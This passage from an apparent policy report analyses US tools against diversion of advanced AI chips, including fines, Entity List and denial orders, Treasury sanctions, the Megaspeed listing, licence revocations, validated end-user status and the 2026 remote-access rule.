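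Congress may raise the maximum fine. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, argued in early 2026 that the present limits were too low, according to the Free Press Journal. CSIS said in September that legislation that could raise fines was still pending. Until a bill becomes law, the limit remains $374,474 or twice the transaction value. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

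### Defendants outside the United States

American agents cannot arrest a seller in Shenzhen, even when the sale is a crime under American law. Because BIS has to respect local law abroad, investigators usually need the host government's help to search an office, obtain bank records or make an arrest.

Extradition is a further obstacle. The United States has no extradition treaty with China and suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. It does have treaties with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Breaking an American licensing rule may not be a crime in Malaysia, for example, although lying to Malaysian customs officers probably is. A friendly government may also hesitate to hand over its own citizens or a major investor. If the defendant never arrives, the case usually stalls, because federal courts generally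 cannot begin a criminal trial without the accused.

In Gatekeeper, for example, Gong and Yuan allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, but the named defendants had businesses in the United States. Prosecutors can therefore remove an American supplier while the Chinese buyer remains free to look for another.

A foreign company is somewhat easier to try because its lawyers can appear for it. In November 2026 a New York jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of violating sanctions on Iran, lying to banks, laundering money and stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). The case was not about AI chips, but it shows that a large Chinese company can face an American jury. Collecting a fine can be harder, because a US court can seize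 money and property within its reach but needs foreign cooperation to take assets elsewhere. A small trading company in Shenzhen with no American assets and no reason to send a lawyer to New York therefore has much less to fear from prosecution.

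## Blacklisting a company

A company that has paid a fine can usually keep buying chips. To stop the purchases, the US government can blacklist the company, which requires no trial and warns every supplier at once. It has three main ways to do this, which news reports often confuse. BIS runs the Entity List and issues denial orders, both of which cover goods, software and technology. The Treasury Department's sanctions go further by also freezing money and property.

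| | Entity List | Denial order | Treasury blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Reasonable cause to believe that a party threatens US security or foreign policy | A violation or conviction; for a temporary order, an imminent violation | The party fits an executive order issued in a declared emergency |
| Who decides | A committee of four or five departments | BIS | Treasury, usually after consulting other departments |
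| Speed | Immediate once BIS files the notice, but agreement can take months | Temporary orders within days; others after a case ends | Immediate on publication |
| What it forbids | Supplying the party without a licence | Taking part in exports under the EAR, or helping the party to do so | Nearly all dealings with Americans |
| Subsidiaries | Not automatically, as of December 2026 | Only those BIS names | All those at least half owned |
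| Way off | Petition and unanimous vote | Expiry, appeal or a deal with BIS | Petition to Treasury, or a lawsuit |

### The Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can blacklist a foreign company before anyone has proved a violation. According to an October 2025 notice, BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A prosecutor needs much more. Suspicious shipping records and a failed inspection might be enough for a listing, but a jury would want to know who arranged the shipments and whether they knew it was illegal.

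The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to blacklist. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. According to a December 2024 Federal Register notice, a simple majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. A single department can therefore block a removal. A company gets no hearing before it is listed.

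Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will treat applications. The strictest entries cover everything subject to the EAR, so even an ordinary American laptop needs a licence, and the seller should expect a refusal. Some entries are milder; for example, the Federal Register's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) records a policy of refusing licences to certain Russian and Belarusian military users but considering applications for food and medicine case by case.

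The licence requirement applies when the listed company buys the goods, receives them along the way or is the final user. It does not generally stop the company from selling its own products or services. A cloud provider on the Entity List can therefore keep serving its customers, unless another rule forbids the service.

To get off the list, a company writes to the committee and argues that the facts were wrong or that it has changed. It cannot appeal the committee's decision within BIS. Courts offer little help, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue in court that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had listed over alleged forced labour, made the first argument, but in 2022 a federal appeals court in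 Washington refused to suspend the listing.

### Denial orders

A denial order usually follows a violation. BIS can impose one at the end of a civil case or include one in a settlement, and it can deny export privileges for up to ten years to a person convicted of an export crime. Denial orders can also name Americans, so BIS can use one against a reseller in Texas that the Entity List would not normally cover.

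A party named in a denial order may not take part in exports under the EAR, whether as buyer, seller or middleman. Nobody else may supply it with items subject to the EAR, help it obtain them, or service American exports it already owns. The ban on servicing is important for data centres because an engineer who repairs a server for a company under a denial order may be violating the order even if the repair needs no new parts.

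A temporary denial order is BIS's fastest tool. The official in charge of export enforcement can sign one without hearing from the other side if it is necessary to prevent an "imminent" violation. A violation can count as imminent if it is about to happen or if it is very likely. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it, for up to a year at a time if there is a pattern of violations. A party that appeals should get a recommendation from an administrative law judge within ten working days and a final decision within another five.

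Suppose BIS learns on Tuesday that a reseller in Singapore plans to ship fifty servers to Shenzhen on Friday. Several departments would struggle to agree on an Entity List notice by then, but one official could sign a temporary order on Wednesday. The freight company and the warehouse would then know they risked penalties by helping. If they ignored the order, BIS would still need the Singaporean authorities to stop the shipment.

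BIS can extend a denial order to related people and companies if necessary to prevent evasion. It has to identify them, so the order does not automatically cover a sister company that BIS has overlooked.

The case of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows how much damage a denial order can do. In 2017 ZTE settled charges over exports to Iran and North Korea, under terms that included a seven-year denial order that BIS suspended. In April 2018 BIS concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and activated the order. ZTE depended on American components and halted its main operations within weeks. BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. A denial order is less effective against a smuggler's shell company, because the owners can register another one.

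### Treasury sanctions

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list of Specially Designated Nationals, or SDNs. When OFAC adds a company to the list, Americans must stop dealing with the company and freeze any of its property they hold. Many foreign banks also stop serving SDNs, because they need access to dollars and do not want to risk sanctions themselves.

This could be worse for a data centre operator than losing its chip supplier. Its machines would still work, but it might be unable to collect payments from customers or repay the loans that financed the machines.

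Before Treasury can sanction a company, the president must declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and issue an order that describes whom Treasury may sanction. Breaking an export rule is not enough by itself. An order against weapons proliferators might cover a company that supplied chips to a missile programme, but it would be harder to apply to one that helped a Chinese online retailer train a chatbot.

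An SDN can ask OFAC to reconsider, and may offer to change its ownership or behaviour. It can also sue under ordinary administrative law. Judges defer heavily to Treasury on national security, but they can review whether its evidence supports the decision.

### The 50 percent rule

Treasury sanctions automatically cover any company in which SDNs directly or indirectly own at least 50 per cent. BIS's lists historically did not, according to the law firm Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*. A company on the Entity List could set up a new subsidiary that needed no extra licences, as long as the goods were not really for the parent.

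In September 2025 BIS closed this gap with its affiliates rule, which copied Treasury's standard. The rule adds up the shares of different listed owners, so if one listed company owned 30 per cent of a data centre operator and another owned 25 per cent, the operator would face the same restrictions as its owners. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule also follows chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company, which owns half of a data centre, the rule covers the holding company. The holding company's entire 50 per cent stake then counts, so the rule covers the data centre too, even though the listed company's indirect share is only a quarter.

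Under this rule, sellers would have to check ownership much more carefully. The trade-law blog International Trade Insights (2025) notes a new red flag, which applies when a seller knows that a customer has a listed owner but cannot work out the size of that owner's stake. The seller would then need a licence.

The rule applied for only about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. On the same day as the extension, China said it would keep its export controls on 16 American entities suspended for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China linked its decision to trade talks with the United States, and the matching dates suggest that the American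 suspension is part of the same bargain. Whether the affiliates rule returns will therefore probably depend on the talks, regardless of how well it would stop diversion.

For now, the Entity List applies to the companies that BIS names and to parts of them that are not legally separate, such as branches. A seller still may not supply a listed company through its unlisted subsidiary.

### The Megaspeed case

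Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents out computing power for AI and was one of Nvidia's larger customers. The press has reported that it acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips, but the US government has not published a figure. BIS opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to the November 2026 joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice. In May 2025, BIS investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

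In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company to check how it was using its chips, and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia's decision bound only Nvidia, so a server maker or distributor with Nvidia chips in stock could still have sold them to Megaspeed if no other rule or contract prevented it. An official listing would have warned those companies too, but it did not come for another 17 months.

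After the inspection, the Justice Department took the lead and began a criminal investigation. Accounts differ on what happened to the Commerce investigation. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to a request from Justice. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Commerce stopped its inquiry and handed it over after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and said that a senior Commerce official had approved. Commerce officials replied that the senior official had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia and had not interfered.

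Prosecutors often ask civil investigators to pause, because civil interviews can show suspects what evidence the government has. That would explain a pause in the investigation, but not fully explain why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List. A listing does not require charges, and Megaspeed had known about the investigation at least since agents interviewed its chief executive.

*US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four other departments had supported a listing for months, but as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it, "commerce has the pen". Axios reported that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the delay at a White House meeting, which Commerce denies. Adding a company takes three of the committee's five votes, so the four departments should have been able to win a vote. Either the committee did not vote, or Commerce did not publish the result.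 In practice, Commerce, which chairs the committee and writes the notice, seems able to delay a decision that it would lose.

The trade talks may also have contributed to the delay. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025. That gap began at about the time the affiliates rule was suspended, although the timing alone does not prove that the talks caused it.

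Pressure grew in November 2026, when Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang briefly lost his job in a scandal over his ties to Alice Huang. Senator Maria Cantwell questioned Commerce's handling of the case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reported, and Senator Pete Ricketts pushed for a listing. BIS's announcement of the remote-access rule that month also suggested friction inside the government. Unusually for an agency, BIS pointed out that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council.

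BIS filed the notice on 23 November, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive. The listing took effect that day, two days before the notice's official publication date, according to *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. Ricketts welcomed the decision but said Commerce still had to explain to Congress why it had taken so long.

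The notice, Federal Register document 2026-23999, names seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Megaspeed International. Every entry covers "all items subject to the EAR" with a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not claim to have proved any diversion.

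One of the other six companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026), although some reports described all six as Megaspeed affiliates. Apex already needed a licence for advanced chips because it has a Chinese parent. The listing extends the licence requirement to everything else subject to the EAR. It does not cover Alibaba itself, and the affiliates rule would not change that, because the rule extends restrictions to the companies a listed company owns, not to the listed company's owner.

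Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports about its business. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use all legal means to defend itself. Its legal options are limited, as Changji Esquel found. Alibaba's best chance is probably to persuade every department on the committee, including those that pressed for the listing of Megaspeed.

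Prosecutors linked Megaspeed to the Super Micro case on 8 December without charging it. The allegation could make it harder for the company to get off the list, even if nobody is convicted.

### Does the listing cover chips made in Taiwan?

Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued within hours that the listing had "ZERO effect". Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and BIS had not applied a foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed. Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "this rule does not ban the shipment of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed". He said BIS had applied such a rule to every other Chinese company it had listed over access to AI chips. In his view, Commerce had either made a drafting mistake or deliberately weakened the listing.

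BIS normally extends the EAR to more of the foreign-made goods going to a listed company by adding a footnote to the company's entry. Megaspeed's entry lacks one, as McGuire says, but this probably matters less than he suggested. An H100 from Taiwan is already subject to the EAR under the worldwide rule for advanced chips, so an entry that covers "all items subject to the EAR" should include it without a footnote.

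Even if Megaspeed were not on the list, it would need a licence for such chips in its main locations. The November 2026 rule requires one for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster. McGuire acknowledged that the new country-wide controls already cover Malaysia, and said he preferred them to listing companies one at a time. For advanced chips, the listing still adds a presumption of denial, and it would apply even if Megaspeed International rented space in a country without such controls, such as Japan.

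Megaspeed may still be able to buy less powerful hardware, as Shilov (2026) notes in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. An ordinary processor made by a Taiwanese company may not be subject to the EAR if it is too weak to count as an advanced chip and has little American content. Megaspeed could then buy it without a licence. Such processors are poor substitutes for H100s when training a large model, but a data centre also needs them to manage storage and networks, and thousands of weaker AI chips can still run smaller models. Adding a footnote to Megaspeed's blacklist entry could close much of this gap.

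If the omission was a mistake, it may be awkward to fix. The committee could have included the footnote in the original entry by majority vote, but it now has to agree unanimously to modify the entry. Any department that opposed the footnote, including Commerce, could block the change.

### The chips Megaspeed already has

After the listing, Megaspeed can still use the hardware it has and rent it out, subject to the separate rules on remote access. The notice does not require the company to return any of that hardware.

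Repairs will become harder. Megaspeed's suppliers now need a licence to send it replacement chips, cables, power supplies, software or technical documents that are subject to the EAR, and BIS will presumably refuse. Software that anyone can freely download is generally outside the regulations, so Megaspeed may still be able to get some updates. It is more likely to lose paid software and direct help from the manufacturer's engineers.

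These problems accumulate slowly. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year and Megaspeed could not replace any of them, about 86 per cent would still be running after three years. By then, newer chips would probably have reduced the value of Megaspeed's stock more than the failures had. Megaspeed could also take parts from broken servers to repair others.

Moving the chips is riskier. Megaspeed International would need a licence to transfer servers to Speedmatrix because Speedmatrix is one of the listed Malaysian companies. A sale to an unlisted Malaysian company would generally need a licence too, under the new country-wide controls, unless the buyer was American-owned. If Megaspeed obtained the chips illegally, buyers and repairers also risk violating General Prohibition 10, and after the joint statement they could hardly claim that they had no warning.

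## Withdrawing licences and trusted status

A company that stays off the blacklists can still lose its supply of chips if BIS withdraws the permission that covers its purchases. BIS can revoke a licence, remove a buyer from its list of trusted recipients, or require a licence for a product that did not previously need one. It can do any of these faster than it can bring a case, and without having to show that anyone broke a rule.

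### How BIS grants and revokes a licence

The exporter usually applies for the licence, and BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The EAR allow 90 days for a decision, not counting the time BIS spends checking the buyer or waiting for assurances from a foreign government. A licence normally lasts four years and often comes with conditions.

Section 750.8 of the EAR lets BIS revise, suspend or revoke any licence "without notice", and it lists no grounds that BIS must establish first. If the goods are already at sea, BIS can order the carrier to return them or unload them at a port on the way.

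Suppose a licence covers 4,000 H100s for a Malaysian data centre, and BIS revokes it after 1,500 have arrived. The other 2,500 cannot be shipped, but the first 1,500 keep running. The operator has probably paid for a building and a power connection sized for all 4,000. It may also struggle to contest the decision, because the licence belongs to the exporter.

Licence applicants have more protection than licence holders. When BIS intends to refuse an application, it must tell the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and give it 20 days to respond. A licence holder has no equivalent right before BIS revokes its licence, even if it has already built a data centre that depends on the licence.

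### Trusted status for data centres

Exporters can ship to validated end users (VEUs) under one general authorisation, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, so VEUs avoid the wait for separate licences. The October 2024 VEU scheme was open to data centres in countries where advanced chips need a licence, except those in Country Group D:5.

In return, the BIS rule published in the Federal Register required a data centre applicant to describe its owners, its links to governments and armed forces, and any dealings with companies on the Entity List. The applicant also had to name its current and potential customers unless the law prevented it.

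The security plan had to cover who could enter the site and who could log in to the network, how the operator recorded activity and vetted staff, and how it would investigate and report an incident. A cloud provider also had to explain how it identified its tenants. More unusually, the applicant had to estimate how much compute each intended use needed, and to keep Chinese-made equipment out of the data centre and Chinese vendors out of its supply chain. The estimates would help BIS notice a customer with far more capacity than its stated business required.

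An otherwise perfect application could still fail, because BIS would consider whether the host government had given assurances about safe and secure use. The operator's own government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments about these assurances.

BIS would set the conditions in an approval letter. They could include barring people who worked for listed companies, or limiting how much computing power customers from certain countries could use. The data centre had to report every six months on its stock of chips, how it was using them, and what each customer was doing, and it had to let American officials review its records on site. It could move chips within the country only to its other approved locations, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad.

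The rule made the status "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation entirely or in part", again without listing grounds. Breaking a condition would be a reason, and so would failing to report a change of ownership, since the operator had to tell BIS promptly about any material change. BIS could also act because its policy had changed.

The End-User Review Committee, which also runs the Entity List, decides who gets trusted status. Its procedures require a unanimous vote to approve a company but only a majority to remove one, so restricting a company is easier than trusting it, as is also the case with the Entity List.

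An operator that lost its status would keep its chips. It would probably still have to meet its conditions, because the rule ended those conditions only when the chips no longer needed a licence or qualified for an exception.

### Has anyone used the programme, and does it still exist?

BIS expected the rule to lead to about ten applications. The list of approved companies it published at the same time covered plants and offices in China and India, mostly in the chip industry, but no data centres. BIS does not appear to have announced an approval since then.

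One likely reason is that the programme kept changing. BIS rewrote it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which split the data centre status into two types and added detailed security standards. Some of those standards were not due to take effect until 15 January 2026, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, but BIS announced before then that it would not enforce the rule. An operator that started an application in October 2024 therefore had about three months before the terms changed, and another four before BIS abandoned the new terms.

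It is unclear what remains of the Data Center VEU programme after the November 2026 rescission. The programme began as a separate rule in October 2024, so BIS could have removed the later additions and kept the original. But removing an amendment does not restore the text it replaced unless BIS writes that text back in. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, writes that BIS removed "the Data Center VEU framework" from the relevant section of the EAR. Gayed also describes the change as the end of a "cap structure", which existed only in the 2025 version. The first description suggests that the whole programme is gone, while the second leaves open whether the original survives.

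This makes little practical difference if no data centre ever held the status. Operators in countries such as Malaysia should plan on applying for individual licences, unless they qualify for the exemption for American-owned companies. The October 2024 rule still describes in detail what the US government wanted from a foreign data centre before trusting it.

### Conditions on sales to China

The January 2026 policy on the H200 and comparable chips relies on individual licences. An exporter that makes the required certifications gets a case-by-case review, but BIS can still refuse the licence. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. The main conditions, from the Federal Register (2026), are as follows.

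| Condition | What the exporter must provide | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Volume cap | Sales figures showing that China and Macau have received no more than half as much as American customers | BIS will presumably refuse the application |
| American supply | Data showing that exports will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity | The exporter must hold back the Chinese order |
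| Independent testing | A certificate from a laboratory before export | The shipment cannot leave |
| Customer checks | A description of the buyer's procedures and physical security | BIS will presumably refuse the application |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud users from China, Russia and six other places | An omission may be a false statement |

The cap limits how much can go to China and Macau relative to American purchases, measured by total processing performance (TPP) since the product first went on sale in the United States. If American customers had bought 600,000 H200s, up to 300,000 could go to China and Macau. Those 300,000 would have a combined TPP of about 4.7 billion, nearly 400 times the threshold at which the November remote-access rule applies to a data centre. Because the count is cumulative, a chip keeps its full allowance even after Americans stop buying it.

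The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses a sample from each batch and checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated. This should stop a seller from shipping a better chip under an H200 label. BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and every exporter that uses it then loses access to case-by-case review until it names another.

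The exporter must confirm that no party on the Entity List, no party under certain weapons-related sanctions, and no military or military-intelligence user "will be granted remote access to the items". The exporter must also obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures "to prevent remote access" by such users. The restriction doesn't cover ordinary Chinese companies, which may rent the chips, but the application must name them if they are intended cloud users.

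If the buyer runs a cloud service, the commitments also cover what its customers make with the chips. The exporter must verify that the buyer or its cloud customers "will not transfer model weights trained on the AI commodities" to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other chips. The buyer and its customers also may not give a barred party "remote access to any algorithm trained on the AI commodities". Read literally, this would stop a Chinese start-up from offering a chatbot trained on licensed H200s to a company on the Entity List, even if the chatbot now ran on Huawei chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule removed BIS's general control on exporting model weights, so this commitment may now be stricter than the law for everyone else.

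The rule is fairly clear about what happens if a condition fails before export, but it sets no special penalty for a failure afterwards. Suppose a data centre in Shanghai receives 5,000 H200s and then rents some to a listed company. If the exporter knew about the plan, its certification was false and it could face a fine or prosecution. If it learns later, it must correct what it told BIS. Either way, BIS would probably revoke what was left of the licence and refuse the next one. The data centre would keep its 5,000 chips, and BIS would struggle to remove them or even confirm who was using them, so the licence conditions have the most force while the buyer still wants more chips.

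### Three withdrawals without a proven breach

Recent American withdrawals of permission show how quickly the government can act, but none of the three best-known cases punished a proven breach.

The first case involved memory-chip factories in China. Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi had held validated end-user (VEU) status for years. Since October 2023, that status had covered almost everything they needed for production that was subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), except the most advanced lithography machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed both plants from the VEU list, along with a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. The bureau published the decision on 2 September 2025, and it took effect on 31 December.

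The notice attributed the decision to the End-User Review Committee but gave no reason. In a press release, BIS described the old arrangement as a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It said it intended to license the plants' existing operations, but not expansion or better technology. BIS expected 1,000 extra licence applications a year and put the added paperwork at 495 hours, or about half an hour per application. That estimate doesn't include the time a factory spends waiting for an answer.

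Just before the deadline, the US government gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026, Reuters reported. The factories kept running, so the immediate damage was small. But a chip factory takes years to pay for itself, and the two companies now had permission for only one year at a time. Washington also gained regular leverage over two South Korean companies it had not accused of diverting anything.

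Nvidia had much less time to adjust. It had designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, to stay within the limits that BIS set in 2023. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China. BIS can impose this requirement by sending a letter to one company, without first publishing a rule. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, but did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the earlier rules.

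Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and it issued the first ones in August, four months after its original decision. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and the large orders that Nvidia had hoped for did not come.

The third case involved AI models instead of chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, although nobody had proved that Anthropic had violated export law. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal lasted only 19 days but affected a service customers were already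 using. Revoking a chip licence usually stops future deliveries and leaves existing machines running, so its effects tend to appear more slowly.

### Notice, review and the courts

The amount of notice also varied between these cases. Samsung and SK Hynix had almost four months, while the H20 requirement applied to Nvidia immediately. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS released the text for public inspection. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way.

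BIS can choose the timing because the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal, invite comments and delay the final rule. It relied on this exemption when it removed the Korean plants and when it loosened the policy on H200s. BIS invited comments on the November rule only after it was in force.

A company that loses a licence normally has 45 days to appeal in writing to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, whose decision is final. This process does not cover changes to the regulations. BIS removes a validated end user by amending a list in the EAR, so a data centre that lost that status probably could not appeal this way.

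Courts offer as little help here as they do to companies on the Entity List. It is hard to argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers when the regulation lets it revoke a licence without notice or stated grounds, and a foreign data centre with no presence in the United States has a weak constitutional claim. An American exporter could at least claim a right to fair procedure, though Nvidia did not sue over the H20. Judges are reluctant to second-guess national security decisions, and a lawsuit could easily outlast the licence and annoy the agency that will decide the company's next application.

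The AI Overwatch Act is a bill that would let Congress review chip sales to stop those that lawmakers consider dangerous. It would therefore do little for a company that lost a licence unfairly.

### How much discretion should BIS have?

There is a good case for letting BIS act quickly. If it learns that a data centre is about to pass 2,000 chips to a barred company, a month's notice would give the operator time to move them. The evidence may also come from an informant or an intercepted message that officials cannot safely reveal. If a suspension proves mistaken, the government could restore the licence and so help the company recover the money it lost, but it can hardly ever get back chips that have reached the wrong buyer.

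The H20 case weakens the last point, because restoring permission did not restore the sales. Unexplained withdrawals also make permission less valuable to everyone who holds it. This can weaken the incentive to follow the rules, because a company that expects to lose its permission anyway has less reason to protect it. Suppose trusted status is worth $10 million a year to a data centre, and the operator could make $25 million by secretly breaking its conditions, with a 30 per cent chance of getting caught and losing the status but no fines or other penalties. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year of losing the status for unrelated political reasons, an honest operator can expect to keep it for about ten years. Cheating then puts $100 million at risk, for an average loss of $30 million, which is more than the operator would gain. If the political risk rises to 25 per cent, the status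 lasts about four years on average, the average loss from cheating falls to $12 million, and cheating becomes profitable.

The same uncertainty discourages investment in security. An operator might spend millions on guards, monitoring and staff vetting if this reliably gave it access to chips for a decade, but it is less likely to do so for a programme that BIS rewrites after three months.

BIS has also left companies unsure which rules it was enforcing. During the 18 months between abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule and rescinding it, companies had to judge the risk themselves, as the law firm Pillsbury observed. BIS had planned to formally rescind the rule at the end of the 2026 fiscal year, 30 September, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, but did so seven weeks after that. So many companies were unsure about the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers that BIS issued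 guidance in May 2026 confirming that it still applied, Baker McKenzie reported. When the rules are this unclear, honest companies may turn down lawful sales, and smugglers can claim they were confused.

BIS could still act quickly and make permission more dependable if it treated suspected diversion differently from a change of policy. When it suspects diversion, it should be able to suspend shipments the same day, but it should then give the company at least a summary of its reasons, and a decision within a fixed time, such as 60 days. When it has only changed its mind about a product or a country, it can usually give several months' notice and let existing orders go through. The Korean factories received something close to that treatment, but Nvidia did not, even though the government had known about the H20 and its Chinese customers for more than a year. A sudden ban may still make sense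 if buyers would use the notice period to stockpile chips, but BIS could limit stockpiling by capping shipments until the change takes effect.

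## When renting computing power falls under export law

Blacklisting a company or revoking its licence stops it from receiving more chips, but not necessarily from renting them. For years, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an H100 could rent thousands of them in Malaysia or Japan under an ordinary commercial contract. The November 2026 remote-access rule closed much of this gap, but only for large amounts of compute outside the United States.

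### Why renting was not an export

The EAR control goods, software and technology. A customer who logs in to a remote computer receives the results of a calculation but no hardware. BIS relied on this distinction in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a letter explaining how it interprets its own rules. It concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed that position in 2014.

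BIS treated software in a similar way. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company could host controlled software on an American server and let foreigners use it without exporting anything, provided the users did not download the software or receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

A company can train an AI model about as well on rented chips as on its own. Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou needs 1,000 H100s for three months. Shipping them to Hangzhou would require a licence. But before November 2026, the start-up could normally have rented them from a Japanese operator, trained the same model and downloaded the weights without anyone needing a licence. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies did not apply, because the chips went to the Japanese operator, and the May 2025 policy on training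 models for barred parties covered only a few such rentals.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he called remote access "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. Huang is mostly right that a renter can do the same things with the chips as an owner, but a renter's access is easier to cut off.

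### Two attempts that stalled

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity and owners of each foreign customer, much as banks do, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could then have restricted particular customers or countries, but the proposal did not by itself forbid renting chips to Chinese companies.

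BIS took comments on the proposed rule until the end of April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. The reporting requirement was based on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks came from an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so his administration could still revive them.

The *Remote Access Security Act* would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access as well as exports. The bill would not itself ban any rentals, but it would let BIS require a licence for them. The U.S. House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill.

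The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and it went to the same committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 if still pending.

### How section 744.24 works

In the November rule, BIS added section 744.24 to the EAR without waiting for Congress. The section requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if they will go into a data centre that supplies a lot of compute to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. Because the licence is for the chips rather than the rental contract, BIS did not have to declare that renting is an export.

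The section covers AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately, as Morrison Foerster explains. The usual allowance for foreign products with little American content does not apply, so a server maker cannot avoid the rule by putting a controlled American chip in a more expensive foreign machine.

The requirement applies to data centres "wherever located" outside the United States, even in countries that otherwise receive chips freely. In July 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in its *News and Updates* that the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there could receive AI chips without a licence. An Emirati operator would presumably still need a licence before renting 1,000 H100s to a company from Beijing.

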